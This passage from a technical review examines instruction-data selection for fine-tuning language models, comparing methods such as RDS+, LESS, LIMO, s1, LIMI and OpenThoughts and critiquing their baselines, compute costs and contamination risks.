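The method cycles through the queries, each time adding the remaining example closest to that query, until the subset is full. When one dataset has to serve several tasks, an example's score for a task is its highest similarity to any of that task's queries, and the method cycles through the tasks instead, adding the highest-scoring remaining example for each. Averaging the scores over tasks worked worse (47.9 against 50.9) because similarities are higher for some tasks than for others. GSM8K scores are well above AlpacaEval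 scores, so an average would mostly select maths.

The weighting probably doesn't explain the method's better results. Using only the last token's hidden state, as the older version did, lowered the average from 46.4 to 45.4, still well above random sampling. Taking turns among queries may have mattered more, since LESS keeps the highest scores overall, which can fill a subset with examples that all resemble the same few queries. The two studies also used different pools, and one trained with LoRA while the other trained the whole model.

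### From 200,000 examples to 5.8 million

Most selection studies use pools of 50,000 to 300,000 examples. To study larger pools, Ivison and colleagues chose 10,000 examples for each of seven tests, first from 200,000 examples of the Tülu 2 pool and then from all 5.8 million. They trained Llama-2-7B on each selection and evaluated it on the matching test. The tests were MMLU, GSM8K, BBH, TyDiQA, HumanEval, AlpacaEval and SQuAD, which has questions about Wikipedia passages.

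| How the 10,000 were chosen | From 200,000 | From 5.8 million |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform random | 40.9 | 40.7 |
| Balanced random | 42.2 | 41.1 |
| Highest perplexity | 34.2 | 30.4 |
| Middling perplexity | 39.4 | 38.9 |
| IFD | 38.7 | 35.8 |
| Similarity, large embedding model (NV-Embed-v2) | 42.7 | 41.6 |
| Similarity, small embedding model (GTR-base) | 42.1 | 46.4 |
| LESS | 44.2 | – |
| RDS+ | 46.4 | 50.5 |

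Selecting from the larger pool improved results for RDS+ and the small embedding model but worsened them for methods that ignore the task. This makes sense because the 10,000 selected examples are 5% of the small pool but only 0.17% of the large one, so their scores are much more extreme. Ranking by similarity then selects the examples most like the task, while ranking by perplexity probably selects the strangest text in the collection. However, the large embedding model also ranks by similarity, and it did slightly worse with the larger pool.

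About 85% of RDS+'s improvement came from two tests, GSM8K (20.9 to 33.9) and AlpacaEval (42.3 to 53.5). Having 29 times as much data to select from added less than a point each on MMLU, BBH, HumanEval and SQuAD. The AlpacaEval result calls for caution because the team used the original version, which doesn't correct for response length. Without AlpacaEval, RDS+ still led uniform random sampling by 5 points on the large pool, and a little over half of that lead came from GSM8K.

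### One dataset for seven tasks

Developers usually want a single model that can do many things, so the team also selected one dataset for all seven tests. It was the same size as the sets Ai2 had put together by hand.

| How the data was chosen | Tülu 2 pool, 326,000 examples, Llama-2-7B | Tülu 3 pool, 939,000 examples, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform random | 44.5 | 74.6 |
| Balanced random | 47.5 | 74.7 |
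| IFD | 35.7 | – |
| Similarity, small embedding model | 48.0 | – |
| Ai2's own mix | 49.5 | 73.3 |
| RDS+, queries from the tests' development data | 50.9 | 76.1 |
| RDS+, queries from WildChat | 47.8 | – |
| RDS+, queries from Arena Hard | 50.4 | 67.3 |

RDS+ came first on both pools. It led Ai2's Tülu 2 mix by 1.4 points and balanced sampling on Tülu 3 by the same margin, but these leads are uncertain because they compare single runs. Only the random scores are averages of three runs. The lead over the Tülu 2 mix also depends on one test, GSM8K, where RDS+ scored 35.2 and the mix scored 22.7. On the other six tests, the mix averaged 0.4 points higher.

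Beating the official Tülu 3 mix is weak evidence for a selection method, because both kinds of random draw beat it too. Ai2 built that mix for purposes these seven tests don't cover, such as safety, which about 111,000 of its examples address.

IFD's average is very low partly because of how SQuAD is scored. IFD scored 17.0 on SQuAD, where random subsets scored above 80. SQuAD scoring compares the model's answer word by word with a short reference. IFD favoured chat data, so the model trained on its selection may have given correct answers in full sentences. Without SQuAD, IFD trailed balanced sampling by about 2 points instead of 12.

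### Whose questions?

RDS+ had an advantage over random sampling because its queries came from the same benchmarks as the test questions. It could therefore look for data with the same subject matter and even the same answer format. The comparison is fair for a developer who has sample questions, but it is less informative about a general assistant, whose users will ask questions unlike the samples.

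The last two rows of the table show an attempt to address this. The team used conversations from WildChat, or prompts from Arena Hard, a benchmark made from difficult requests by real users, as queries in place of benchmark questions. On the Tülu 2 pool, WildChat queries did about as well as balanced random sampling, and Arena Hard queries nearly matched queries from the evaluation benchmarks themselves. Ivison and colleagues took this as a sign that a good query set leads to data that generalises to unseen tasks.

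Their Tülu 3 result contradicts this. With Arena Hard queries, RDS+ averaged 67.3, more than seven points below random sampling. It had the best AlpacaEval score of any subset, at 84.5, but fell to 66.3 on SQuAD and 49.4 on TyDiQA, compared with around 88 and 70 for random sampling. Arena Hard consists of demanding chat requests, and the queries evidently selected data for that kind of task. The Tülu 2 pool showed a milder version of this pattern, with a high AlpacaEval score making up for losses elsewhere.

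### When selection repays its cost

RDS+ has to read the whole pool before it can select anything. Write $N$ for the number of parameters, $T$ for the tokens in an example, $k$ for the budget and $|D|$ for the size of the pool. Training takes about $6N$ operations per token and reading takes about $2N$. With two epochs of training, the team estimates the total as

$$2T \cdot 6N \cdot k + 2T \cdot 2N \cdot |D| = 12NT\left(k + \frac{|D|}{3}\right)$$

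Scoring the pool therefore costs as much as training on a third of it, which for Tülu 2 is 1.94 million examples.

Selecting 10,000 examples with RDS+ and training on them takes as much compute as training on 1.95 million random examples. A subset that small has trouble beating the random one, however well it is chosen. Selecting and training on 326,000 examples takes as much compute as training on about 2.27 million random ones. At that size, though, RDS+ scores within 0.1 points of a model trained on all 5.8 million, so the random subset has little room to do better. Ivison and colleagues put the break-even point at roughly 326,000 selected examples. With more than a million, RDS+ beat training on the full pool.

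That threshold would rise with a larger pool and fall if scoring took less compute. The formula also counts two passes over the pool, although RDS+ as described needs only one, so the true break-even point may come earlier. By the same accounting, scoring with LESS takes one and a half times as much compute as training on everything, which is why the team didn't run it on the large pool.

A model smaller than the one being trained can score the data. When the team used eight models to select data from a pool of 100,000, and trained eight models on each selection, the average scores ranged only from 60.5 to 63.0. The smallest selector, with 1.5 billion parameters, averaged 61.9, and the two 70-billion-parameter selectors averaged about 62.5. If the smallest selector chose data for a 70-billion-parameter model, scoring the whole Tülu 2 pool would take only as much compute as training that model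 on about 42,000 examples.

Yin and Rush (2024), in *Compute-Constrained Data Selection*, had already asked what to do when selection and training share a fixed amount of compute, $K$:

$$C_{\text{train}}(S) + \sum_{x \in D} C_{\text{score}}(x) \le K$$

They trained over 600 models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, with MMLU, BBH or IFEval as the target task. The selection method that needed the least compute, almost none, was BM25, a search-engine formula that scores texts by the words they share. They estimated that perplexity took about 35 times as much compute as a small embedding model, and LESS nearly 190 times as much.

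For a fixed number of training examples, LESS did best. For a fixed amount of compute, simpler methods that needed less of it did better with the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models, because the compute used for gradients would have helped more as extra training. Perplexity and LESS were worth their compute only when a 7-billion-parameter model chose data for a 70-billion-parameter one. Yin and Rush conclude that the trained model must be about five times as large as the selecting model for perplexity to be worthwhile, and ten times as large for gradients. The fivefold figure is an extrapolation, since they didn't train a 35-billion-parameter model. They found that LESS could be worthwhile at 7 billion parameters if a developer reused its gradients for about 20 different tasks.

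Their setting was less favourable to selection than that of Ivison and colleagues, because they used a much smaller pool and assumed a single epoch. Each extra epoch adds to the compute needed for training but not for scoring. *Computational Budget Should Be Considered in Data Selection* (2025) uses an algorithm to select how many examples to use as well as which ones, since a smaller subset leaves compute for more passes over each example.

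### Separating the representation from the choosing rule

LESS and RDS+ differ in how they represent examples and in how they use the resulting similarities to select them. Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues varied these two steps separately in *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (2026). They selected between 500 and 10,000 examples for each of five tasks from a pool of about 198,000 from Tülu 2.

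To compare representations, they sorted the pool by similarity to the queries, divided it into ten bands, and trained Llama-2-7B on 500 examples from each. With LESS's gradients, the loss on the queries rose steadily from the nearest band to the farthest. With RDS+ and a small embedding model, the loss showed little or no such pattern, and the farthest band sometimes gave the lowest loss. Gradients therefore predict much better which examples will lower the loss.

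But a lower loss didn't always mean better answers. In the nearest band, the embedding model's examples led to higher test scores than LESS's on four of the five tasks, despite a much higher loss. Across all budgets, with the same turn-taking rule for every representation, LESS did best on BBH, TyDiQA and MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), while RDS+ did best on GSM8K. On HumanEval, random sampling was competitive at the larger budgets.

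The rule for choosing examples also mattered. LESS's original rule, which keeps the examples with the highest similarity to any query, did worse than the alternatives on three of the five tasks. Taking turns worked best for small subsets. For larger ones, the best rules used optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another as efficiently as possible, to spread the selection according to how the queries are distributed. This suggests that RDS+ beat LESS in the earlier study partly because of its selection rule, though that study reports taking turns for all the methods that compare examples with queries.

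Selection helped most at 500 or 1,000 examples, and the advantage generally shrank towards 10,000. A likely reason is that close matches run out. GSM8K had only eight queries, so at the largest budget each had to supply 1,250 examples. Nayak and colleagues also offer a theorem. If $L$ is the test loss, $S^{*}$ is the subset of size $k$ closest to the query set $Q$, and $R$ is a random subset of the same size, then with high probability

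$$L(R) - L(S^{*}) \le C\left(C_d\,\Delta\,k^{-1/d} + \Delta\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2k}} + W(D, Q) + W(S^{*}, Q)\right)$$

Here $W$ measures the distance between two sets of examples, $\Delta$ is the diameter of the pool, $d$ is the number of dimensions, $\delta$ sets the confidence level, and $C$ and $C_d$ are constants. The first two terms shrink as the budget grows, so the maximum possible gain from selection shrinks too.

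The theorem explains less than it seems to, and the experiments are better evidence than its bound. With LESS's 8,192 dimensions, going from 500 to 10,000 examples reduces $k^{-1/d}$ by about 0.04%. The researchers note that the data may vary in far fewer dimensions, in which case the term would fall faster. But the mismatch between pool and queries, $W(D, Q)$, doesn't depend on the budget, and the proof assumes a strongly convex loss, which neural networks don't have.

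These results roughly agree with the earlier study of RDS+ where the two overlap, at 10,000 examples chosen from about 200,000, though they may seem to conflict with RDS+'s success at 326,000 examples. RDS+ beat uniform random sampling by 5.5 points in the earlier study, but most of that lead came from AlpacaEval, which Nayak and colleagues left out because of its cost. On the four tests that both studies used, the earlier lead was 2.3 points. Nobody has yet repeated the larger experiments while controlling separately for the representation and the selection rule.

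Example length may also affect these results. Nayak and colleagues found that RDS+ chose longer examples than LESS on every task, and they suspect that this helped it at larger budgets. The comparisons on the Tülu pools matched the number of examples but not the number of tokens.

### How open models choose their data

A budget of 10,000 examples is far smaller than the sets that developers of open models use. The Tülu 2 set had 326,000 examples and the Tülu 3 set had 939,000. The set for the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model in *Olmo 3* (2025), Ai2's next family, had 2.27 million. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) lists 2.93 million for its reasoning model and 2.15 million for the version that answers directly, though the reasoning set has 14 times as many tokens.

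None of these sets came from ranking a pool and keeping the top examples. According to *Tulu 3* (2024), the team first looked for skills on which a model trained on the Tülu 2 data lagged behind the best models. For each skill, they gathered or generated data and kept the mixture that gave the best score on that skill alone. They then combined these mixtures, added or removed whole datasets to improve skills that still lagged, and cut down the largest datasets.

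*Olmo 3* describes a similar process with more filtering. The team removed reasoning traces that were incomplete or very repetitive, code that failed its tests, and answers that broke the prompt's explicit requirements. They then trained a model on a base set of 100,000 examples and measured the effect of adding up to 100,000 more from each candidate source. Adding prompts with precise formatting requirements raised IFEval from 35.7 to 70.4 but lowered a coding score from 35.4 to 25.0. Nearly every source helped on at least one test, so the final mix includes some of each.

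This is also targeted selection, but it selects datasets instead of examples and uses the developer's benchmarks instead of a query set. It takes a training run for each candidate, but it measures the data's effect directly instead of predicting it from similarity. It can also conflict with selection for diversity. The largest part of the Olmo 3 reasoning set has about 753,000 maths examples, but it may contain only around 47,000 distinct problems because it repeats each one up to 16 times with different solutions.

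The team also deleted training examples that overlapped heavily with benchmark questions. Any developer who selects by similarity to a benchmark should do the same, because leaked test questions would be among the closest matches.

Automatic selection may help less when developers have already curated the pool carefully. Nayak and colleagues repeated their experiments on 200,000 examples from Dolci Instruct, the SFT data for Olmo 3's direct-answer models, with five base models including SmolLM3 and Qwen3. LESS was still the best on TyDiQA, but RDS+ and the embedding model often matched or beat it on maths, code and BBH. No selection rule won consistently, and random sampling was competitive at the larger budgets, which the researchers attribute to Ai2's careful curation of the pool.

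## Small curated sets for reasoning and agent tasks

Ai2 trained its reasoning models on more than two million examples, but in early 2025 other researchers reported that about a thousand could be enough. Reasoning models often check steps in their traces and try a new approach when one fails. OpenAI and DeepSeek had built such models with large-scale reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts many problems and training reinforces successful attempts. Once DeepSeek and Google made their models' traces visible, anyone could use them as responses for SFT.

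### LIMO: 817 maths problems

*LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) started from tens of millions of maths problems. It removed those that a small maths model could solve in a few attempts, and kept only those on which much stronger models, including DeepSeek's R1, had a low success rate. It then sampled across topics and levels of difficulty, which left 817 problems.

For each problem, they collected solutions from people and from several models, and discarded those with wrong answers. They read the rest and decided that good solutions gave more detail at the hard steps, introduced ideas gradually and included frequent checks. They then used rules and a language model to pick solutions with these features.

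The starting model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, had already been fine-tuned as an assistant. The table shows three of the ten tests. AIME 2024 has 30 problems from a contest for strong American high-school students, MATH500 has 500 competition problems, and GPQA has graduate-level science questions.

| Training data | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA | Average of ten tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.5 | 79.4 | 48.0 | 49.9 |
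| NuminaMath (100,000 examples) | 6.5 | 59.2 | 25.8 | 32.3 |
| OpenThoughts-114k (114,000) | 50.2 | 80.6 | 42.9 | 58.3 |
| LIMO (817) | 57.1 | 94.8 | 66.7 | 72.8 |

Ye and colleagues concluded that a model with enough knowledge from pretraining can learn complex reasoning from "minimal but precisely orchestrated demonstrations of cognitive processes". Their conclusion extends the superficial alignment hypothesis from the format of an answer to the reasoning behind it.

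Neither large dataset makes a good comparison. NuminaMath's solutions are ordinary worked answers without long traces, and training on them made the model much worse, so its low score reflects the type of response more than the number of examples. The OpenThoughts result looks too low. The OpenThoughts team trained its own 32-billion-parameter model on the dataset and reported an average maths score of 83.7, apparently over AIME 2024, MATH500 and AMC 2023. On those three tests, LIMO averaged 81.3 and Ye and colleagues' version of the OpenThoughts model averaged only 70.4.

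LIMO has no random baseline of the same size, but another of its experiments is similar. Ye and colleagues took 500 random problems from past AIME contests, had R1 write the solutions, and fine-tuned the same model on them. It scored 51.5% on AIME 2024, a gain of 35 points, compared with 41 for the full LIMO procedure. With 500 random easy problems, the score was 16% lower. If that means percentage points, even easy problems with R1's solutions roughly doubled the starting score. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from training on long traces, and some from harder problems. LIMO's filtering may have added a few more points, but past AIME problems also closely resemble the test.

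Ye and colleagues also sorted solutions to 500 of their problems into five levels of quality. A model trained on the best level scored about 15 points higher on AIME and 12 points higher on MATH500 than one trained on the worst. But the worst solutions mostly just listed the basic steps, so the comparison is again partly between long traces and short ones.

### s1: from 59,000 examples to 1,000

The other well-known result did include a random baseline. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, gathered 59,029 questions from 16 sources, about half of them from NuminaMath, and had Google's Gemini write a trace and an answer for each. They then selected 1,000 in three stages:

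1. For quality, they removed failed requests to Gemini and examples with formatting faults, leaving 51,581.
2. For difficulty, they removed every question that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct or Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct could solve, leaving 24,496.
3. For diversity, they had Claude sort the questions into fields such as geometry and quantum theory. They repeatedly picked a field at random, then drew a question from it with a preference for long traces.

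That preference for long traces was strong. A question's chance of selection is proportional to $2^{-r}$, where $r$ is its rank by trace length within its field. In a large field, the longest trace has a 50% chance, the second longest 25%, and the top five together 97%, so this stage comes close to taking the longest traces from every field.

The team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the result, called s1K, in 26 minutes on 16 GPUs. The model's AIME 2024 score rose from 26.7% to 50.0%, and to 56.7% with "budget forcing", which stops the model from ending its trace and adds the word "Wait" to make it continue. Only 53.6% of the traces in s1K reach a correct answer. The team accepted this because they wanted to teach the reasoning process.

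They compared s1K with four other training sets. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals for the difference from s1K, in percentage points:

| Training set | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 at random | 36.7 (−26.7 to −3.3) | 90.6 (−4.8 to 0.0) | 52.0 (−12.6 to 2.5) |
| 1,000 spread evenly across fields | 26.7 (−40.0 to −10.0) | 91.2 (−4.0 to 0.2) | 54.6 (−10.1 to 5.1) |
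| 1,000 with the longest traces | 33.3 (−36.7 to 0.0) | 90.4 (−5.0 to −0.2) | 59.6 (−5.1 to 10.1) |
| All 59,000 | 53.3 (−13.3 to 20.0) | 92.8 (−2.6 to 2.2) | 58.1 (−6.6 to 8.6) |
| s1K | 50.0 | 93.0 | 57.6 |

Muennighoff and colleagues conclude that quality, difficulty and diversity all matter and work best together. The scores suggest this, but most of the evidence comes from AIME, where each problem is worth 3.3 points. The s1K model solved 15 of the 30 problems, and the model trained on randomly chosen data solved 11. The interval for that difference barely excludes zero. Resampling would give the same interval if the s1K model solved exactly four problems that the other model missed and their results matched on the rest. An exact sign test on four such problems gives a p-value of 0.125.

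The intervals also account only for the choice of test problems, not for differences between random draws. Muennighoff and colleagues report that scores can change significantly when they re-evaluate the same model. In a trace thousands of tokens long, a tiny numerical difference can change one token and eventually the answer. Scores also depend on evaluation settings. Before further fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct scored 26.7% on AIME 2024 in this study and 16.5% in LIMO, a gap of about three problems.

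Another problem with the random baseline is that its mix of sources differs from s1K's. Before the diversity stage, the team selected 384 examples from sources they considered good enough to need no more filtering. The published algorithm takes every correct example from AIME and GPQA, plus correct MATH examples with long traces. None of these questions appears in the tests, but the tests come from the same three families. A random 1,000 examples from the pool would contain only about 15 AIME problems and 6 from GPQA. Some of s1K's advantage may therefore come from selecting questions similar to the tests. A random draw with the same mix of sources would have checked this.

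The comparison with the full pool is just as uncertain. Training on all 59,000 examples took 394 GPU hours instead of 7, and the resulting model solved one more AIME problem. The interval for the full pool runs from 13 points worse than s1K to 20 points better, so the result is weak evidence that the other 58,000 examples added nothing.

### LIMI: 78 agent sessions

Three of the LIMO researchers also worked on a version for agents, which carry out tasks by calling tools and reacting to the results. For *LIMI*, Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2025) collected 60 requests from developers and researchers and added 18 that GPT-5 wrote from code changes on GitHub. Four PhD students worked through each request with GPT-5 until it succeeded, and the team kept the full record of the session. The records average 42,400 tokens and total about 3.3 million, about 70% as many as s1K.

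The team fine-tuned GLM-4.5, an open model with 355 billion parameters, and its score on the ten tasks of AgencyBench rose from 45.1% to 73.5%. Fine-tuning it instead on 10,000 coding-agent examples from another source raised the score to only 47.8%. Two other sets, with 7,610 and 260 examples, lowered the score to 36.7% and 29.2%.

Xiao and colleagues take this as evidence that careful curation matters more than scale. But LIMI's sessions covered software development and research, the same two kinds of work as AgencyBench, while the other datasets came from different tasks and tools. The team had generated several thousand requests from GitHub, so they could have recorded sessions for a random 78 of them as a control. *PRIOR* (2026), a study of tool use, describes a stricter control, a random sample that approximately matches the selected examples in source, type of tool, number of tool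 calls and length.

The training data may also be contaminated with a test task. The paper illustrates its requests with a five-part project to build the board game Gomoku, from a basic interface to an advanced computer opponent. One of AgencyBench's ten tasks is a Gomoku project with the same progression. If the illustrated request was among the 78 used for training, the model trained on something very close to a test task, but the illustration may instead come from the benchmark.

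Gains were much smaller on seven other scores for coding and tool use. The average rose from 42.1 to 45.6 when the models worked in the environment used for the training sessions, and from 48.7 to about 50 without it. The paper's larger gain, from 43.0 to 57.2, includes the AgencyBench scores. The 78 sessions clearly helped with tasks like those in the training data but did not make the model much better in general.

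### OpenThoughts: testing each step

Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *OpenThoughts*, ran more than 1,000 experiments on how to build a reasoning dataset. In the main experiments, they changed one step at a time, made 31,600 examples with each version, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on each set. R1 wrote the responses, except in experiments that compared teachers (the models that write the responses). The scores below are averages over eight tests in maths, code and science.

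The source of the questions made a large difference. Among 27 sources of coding questions, the best led to an average of 38.8 and the worst to 21.6. The team then combined the best sources in equal parts:

| Number of sources | Code questions | Maths questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39.9 | 37.6 | 33.6 |
| 2 | 41.3 | 34.3 | 33.7 |
| 4 | 38.6 | 34.7 | 32.2 |
| 8 | 37.0 | 35.8 | 31.1 |
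| Up to 16 | 36.4 | 33.8 | 30.8 |

One or two sources worked best in each subject, and Guha and colleagues conclude that the quality of sources matters more than their diversity. But the team ranked sources by performance and added them in that order, so each new source was weaker than the ones before it. The experiment therefore shows that diversity didn't make up for weaker sources, but it didn't test whether diversity helps when the sources are equally good.

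Next they tried 37 ways of filtering questions, each against a random selection from the same sources. Only 19 did better than random on average. The table shows random selection and two of the most successful rules. The first number is the average over all eight tests and the second covers only tests in the same subject as the questions:

| How the questions were chosen | Code questions | Maths questions | Science questions |
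|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 39.7 / 28.6 | 35.2 / 56.6 | 33.8 / 44.6 |
| Longest answers from GPT-4.1-mini | 40.5 / 26.8 | 41.9 / 66.0 | 35.9 / 50.9 |
| Hardest, as rated by GPT-4o-mini | 43.0 / 27.7 | 35.5 / 59.3 | 33.5 / 46.4 |

Choosing maths questions that drew long answers beat random selection by more than nine points on the maths tests. The gap is too large to dismiss as noise, but these questions probably also led to longer traces from R1, and the comparison didn't match the number of tokens. The rule was also fragile, since the average over all tests fell to 6.8 when GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers instead.

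Choosing hard code questions raised the overall average, but random selection did slightly better on the coding tests. The gain came from maths and science tests, and it may not last when the code examples are mixed with data from other subjects. In a separate experiment, Guha and colleagues compared models trained on two different sets of code examples, which scored 47.3 and 36.7 on GPQA. When they added each set to the same science examples, both combinations scored 52.7.

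Asking the teacher for several answers to each question worked about as well as finding more questions. With 16 answers each, 31,600 examples need only about 2,000 questions. In science, this scored 36.2, compared with 35.0 for one answer each, and in code it scored 41.3 against 39.8. In maths, one answer each did better, at 41.7 against 40.1. (The science and maths figures are for sets without exact duplicate questions, and the code figures are for sets that kept them.)

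Filtering the answers helped little. The team generated 63,200 answers and tried several ways of choosing half of them. In maths, a random half scored 41.6, higher than any of the seven filters. Filtering by GPT-4o-mini's check of correctness scored 40.0. Some filters beat a random half in code and science, but none clearly beat using all the answers. Like s1K's many wrong traces, this suggests that a trace can be useful even when its final answer is wrong. The effect may depend on model size, though. On an earlier version of the dataset, removing answers that failed verification hurt a 7-billion-parameter model but helped a 32-billion-parameter one.

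The final dataset has 1.2 million examples, or about 75,000 questions with 16 answers each. Trained on 100,000 of these examples, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 54.3% on AIME 2024, 41.0% on AIME 2025 and 89.0% on MATH500. Trained on all 1.2 million, it scored 69.0%, 53.3% and 90.0%. Scores on the harder AIME problems kept rising, in line with the power law that Raghavendra and colleagues found for maths, but MATH500 scores had almost levelled off, so testing only on MATH500 could easily make the extra million examples look useless.

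This doesn't directly contradict s1, which used a larger model and a different pool. The dataset also contains no safety examples, and the share of harmful requests that drew a fully harmful response rose from 14.5% for the starting model to 55.5%.

### Starting models, teachers and contamination

A small set can only work this well if the model already has most of the ability. Ye and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning an older model of the same size, Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, on LIMO's data. It scored 10.0% on AIME 2024 and 60.4% on MATH500, compared with 57.1% and 94.8% for the newer Qwen2.5 model. They attribute the gap to Qwen2.5's better pretraining on maths and code, although the two models may also differ in their later training.

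More data can apparently make up for some of this. When Guha and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100,000 examples, its AIME 2024 score rose from 4.7% to 37.0%. That model is a quarter the size of Qwen1.5-32B and also started with little ability on such problems. The number of examples needed therefore depends heavily on the starting model, and a thousand may not be enough for a model with less maths in its pretraining.

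The choice of teacher can matter as much as the choice of questions. A week after releasing s1, Muennighoff and colleagues replaced Gemini's traces with R1's for the same 1,000 questions. Without budget forcing, the AIME 2025 score rose from 26.7% to 50.0%, a gain of seven problems. With traces from Claude 3.7, Guha and colleagues got 40.0% on AIME 2024, 87.0% on MATH500 and 51.5% on GPQA. These scores are close to those for 1,000 random questions with Gemini's traces, so a poorly suited teacher can cancel out the benefit of careful selection.

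A weaker model can be a better teacher. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the makers of Qwen, scored lower than R1 on most of the code and science tests, but students trained on its traces did better. Some models' traces are also more repetitive than others'. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) reports that deleting random steps did much more damage to traces from OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b than to R1's. Deleting a fifth of R1's steps even raised the student's score on one hard maths test by a relative 5%. A thousand traces from one model may therefore contain much more useful material than a thousand traces of the same length from another.

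Benchmark contamination is harder to assess. Muennighoff and colleagues removed training questions that shared eight consecutive words with a test question, and Guha and colleagues used a similar filter that missed only 12 of 3,092 questions planted as a check. But these filters can't remove test questions from a model's pretraining data. AIME 2024 took place months before Qwen2.5 was released, so its problems could well have been in that model's pretraining data.

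AIME 2025 took place after s1 was first released. Without budget forcing, the original s1 model scored 50.0% on AIME 2024 and 26.7% on AIME 2025, and LIMO's score fell from 56.3% to 44.6%. Contamination could explain part of these drops, but the newer problems may just be harder, since R1's score also fell, from 79.8% to 70.0%. A later version of s1, trained on R1's reasoning traces, fell only from 56.7% to 50.0%. Both versions of s1 started from the same model, so contaminated pretraining alone can't explain why the original fell so much further.

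### Length and random controls in later work

Later studies agree that long traces help on hard problems, but they don't all find them best for every task. In *InfiAlign* (2025), selecting 17,100 examples by response length beat random sampling by 7.7 points on maths. In *Logics-STEM* (2026), selecting 200,000 examples for Qwen3-8B only by length raised scores on AIME and another hard contest but significantly lowered them on MATH500, GPQA and a broader maths test. The team sampled from a range of lengths instead.

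According to the survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), fewer than 1,000 carefully chosen examples are often enough to bring out reasoning, and in extreme cases as few as ten. This shows that small sets can work, but not that they work because of how the examples were chosen. In the experiments for *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, smaller versions of the dataset at first gave better results. That advantage disappeared in a comparison of subsets from a single pool, because the earlier versions had differed in content as well as size.

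Reported gains from newer selection methods are modest. *Reasoning Quality Emerges Early* (2026) selects traces for difficulty and variety using only their opening tokens, and beats earlier methods by at most 1.7% on maths and medicine. That margin is much smaller than the gap between teacher models on s1K's questions.

### When reinforcement learning follows

Developers often use SFT to prepare a reasoning model for RL, but the data that gives the highest score after SFT may not be the best preparation. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) compared repeated training on a few examples with training on more varied examples without repetition. Repetition gave better scores after SFT, by up to 8.75% on MATH500. But in one comparison, the model trained on varied data scored 5% lower after SFT and 5.94% higher after RL. Methods like s1, which made five passes over its 1,000 examples, were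 tested straight after SFT, so their results may not show how well they prepare a model for RL.

Too much SFT may also limit how much RL can improve the model. *SPEAR* (2026) divided a maths dataset between the two stages when training Qwen3-4B and got the best final result with 30% of the data used for SFT. But every example moved to SFT was one fewer for RL, so the decline beyond 30% could come from too little RL instead of too much SFT. The best amount of SFT probably also depends on the model. In *Reassessing the Role of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), a study of models that work with images, SFT before RL helped weak models more than strong ones. Weak models rarely solve a problem at first, so RL has few successes to reinforce.

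The survey *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025) found that about half the papers it covers skip SFT before RL, and it calls the best amount of SFT an open question. Guha and colleagues list the lack of RL experiments as a limitation, and the main s1 and LIMO results also come from SFT alone.

SFT might replace RL, but probably not with a thousand examples. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) increased the amount of SFT data in steps to match what a model would see during RL. Matching the number of correct attempts at each problem greatly improved performance on new kinds of task, but SFT generalised about as well as RL only when the total number of attempts matched.
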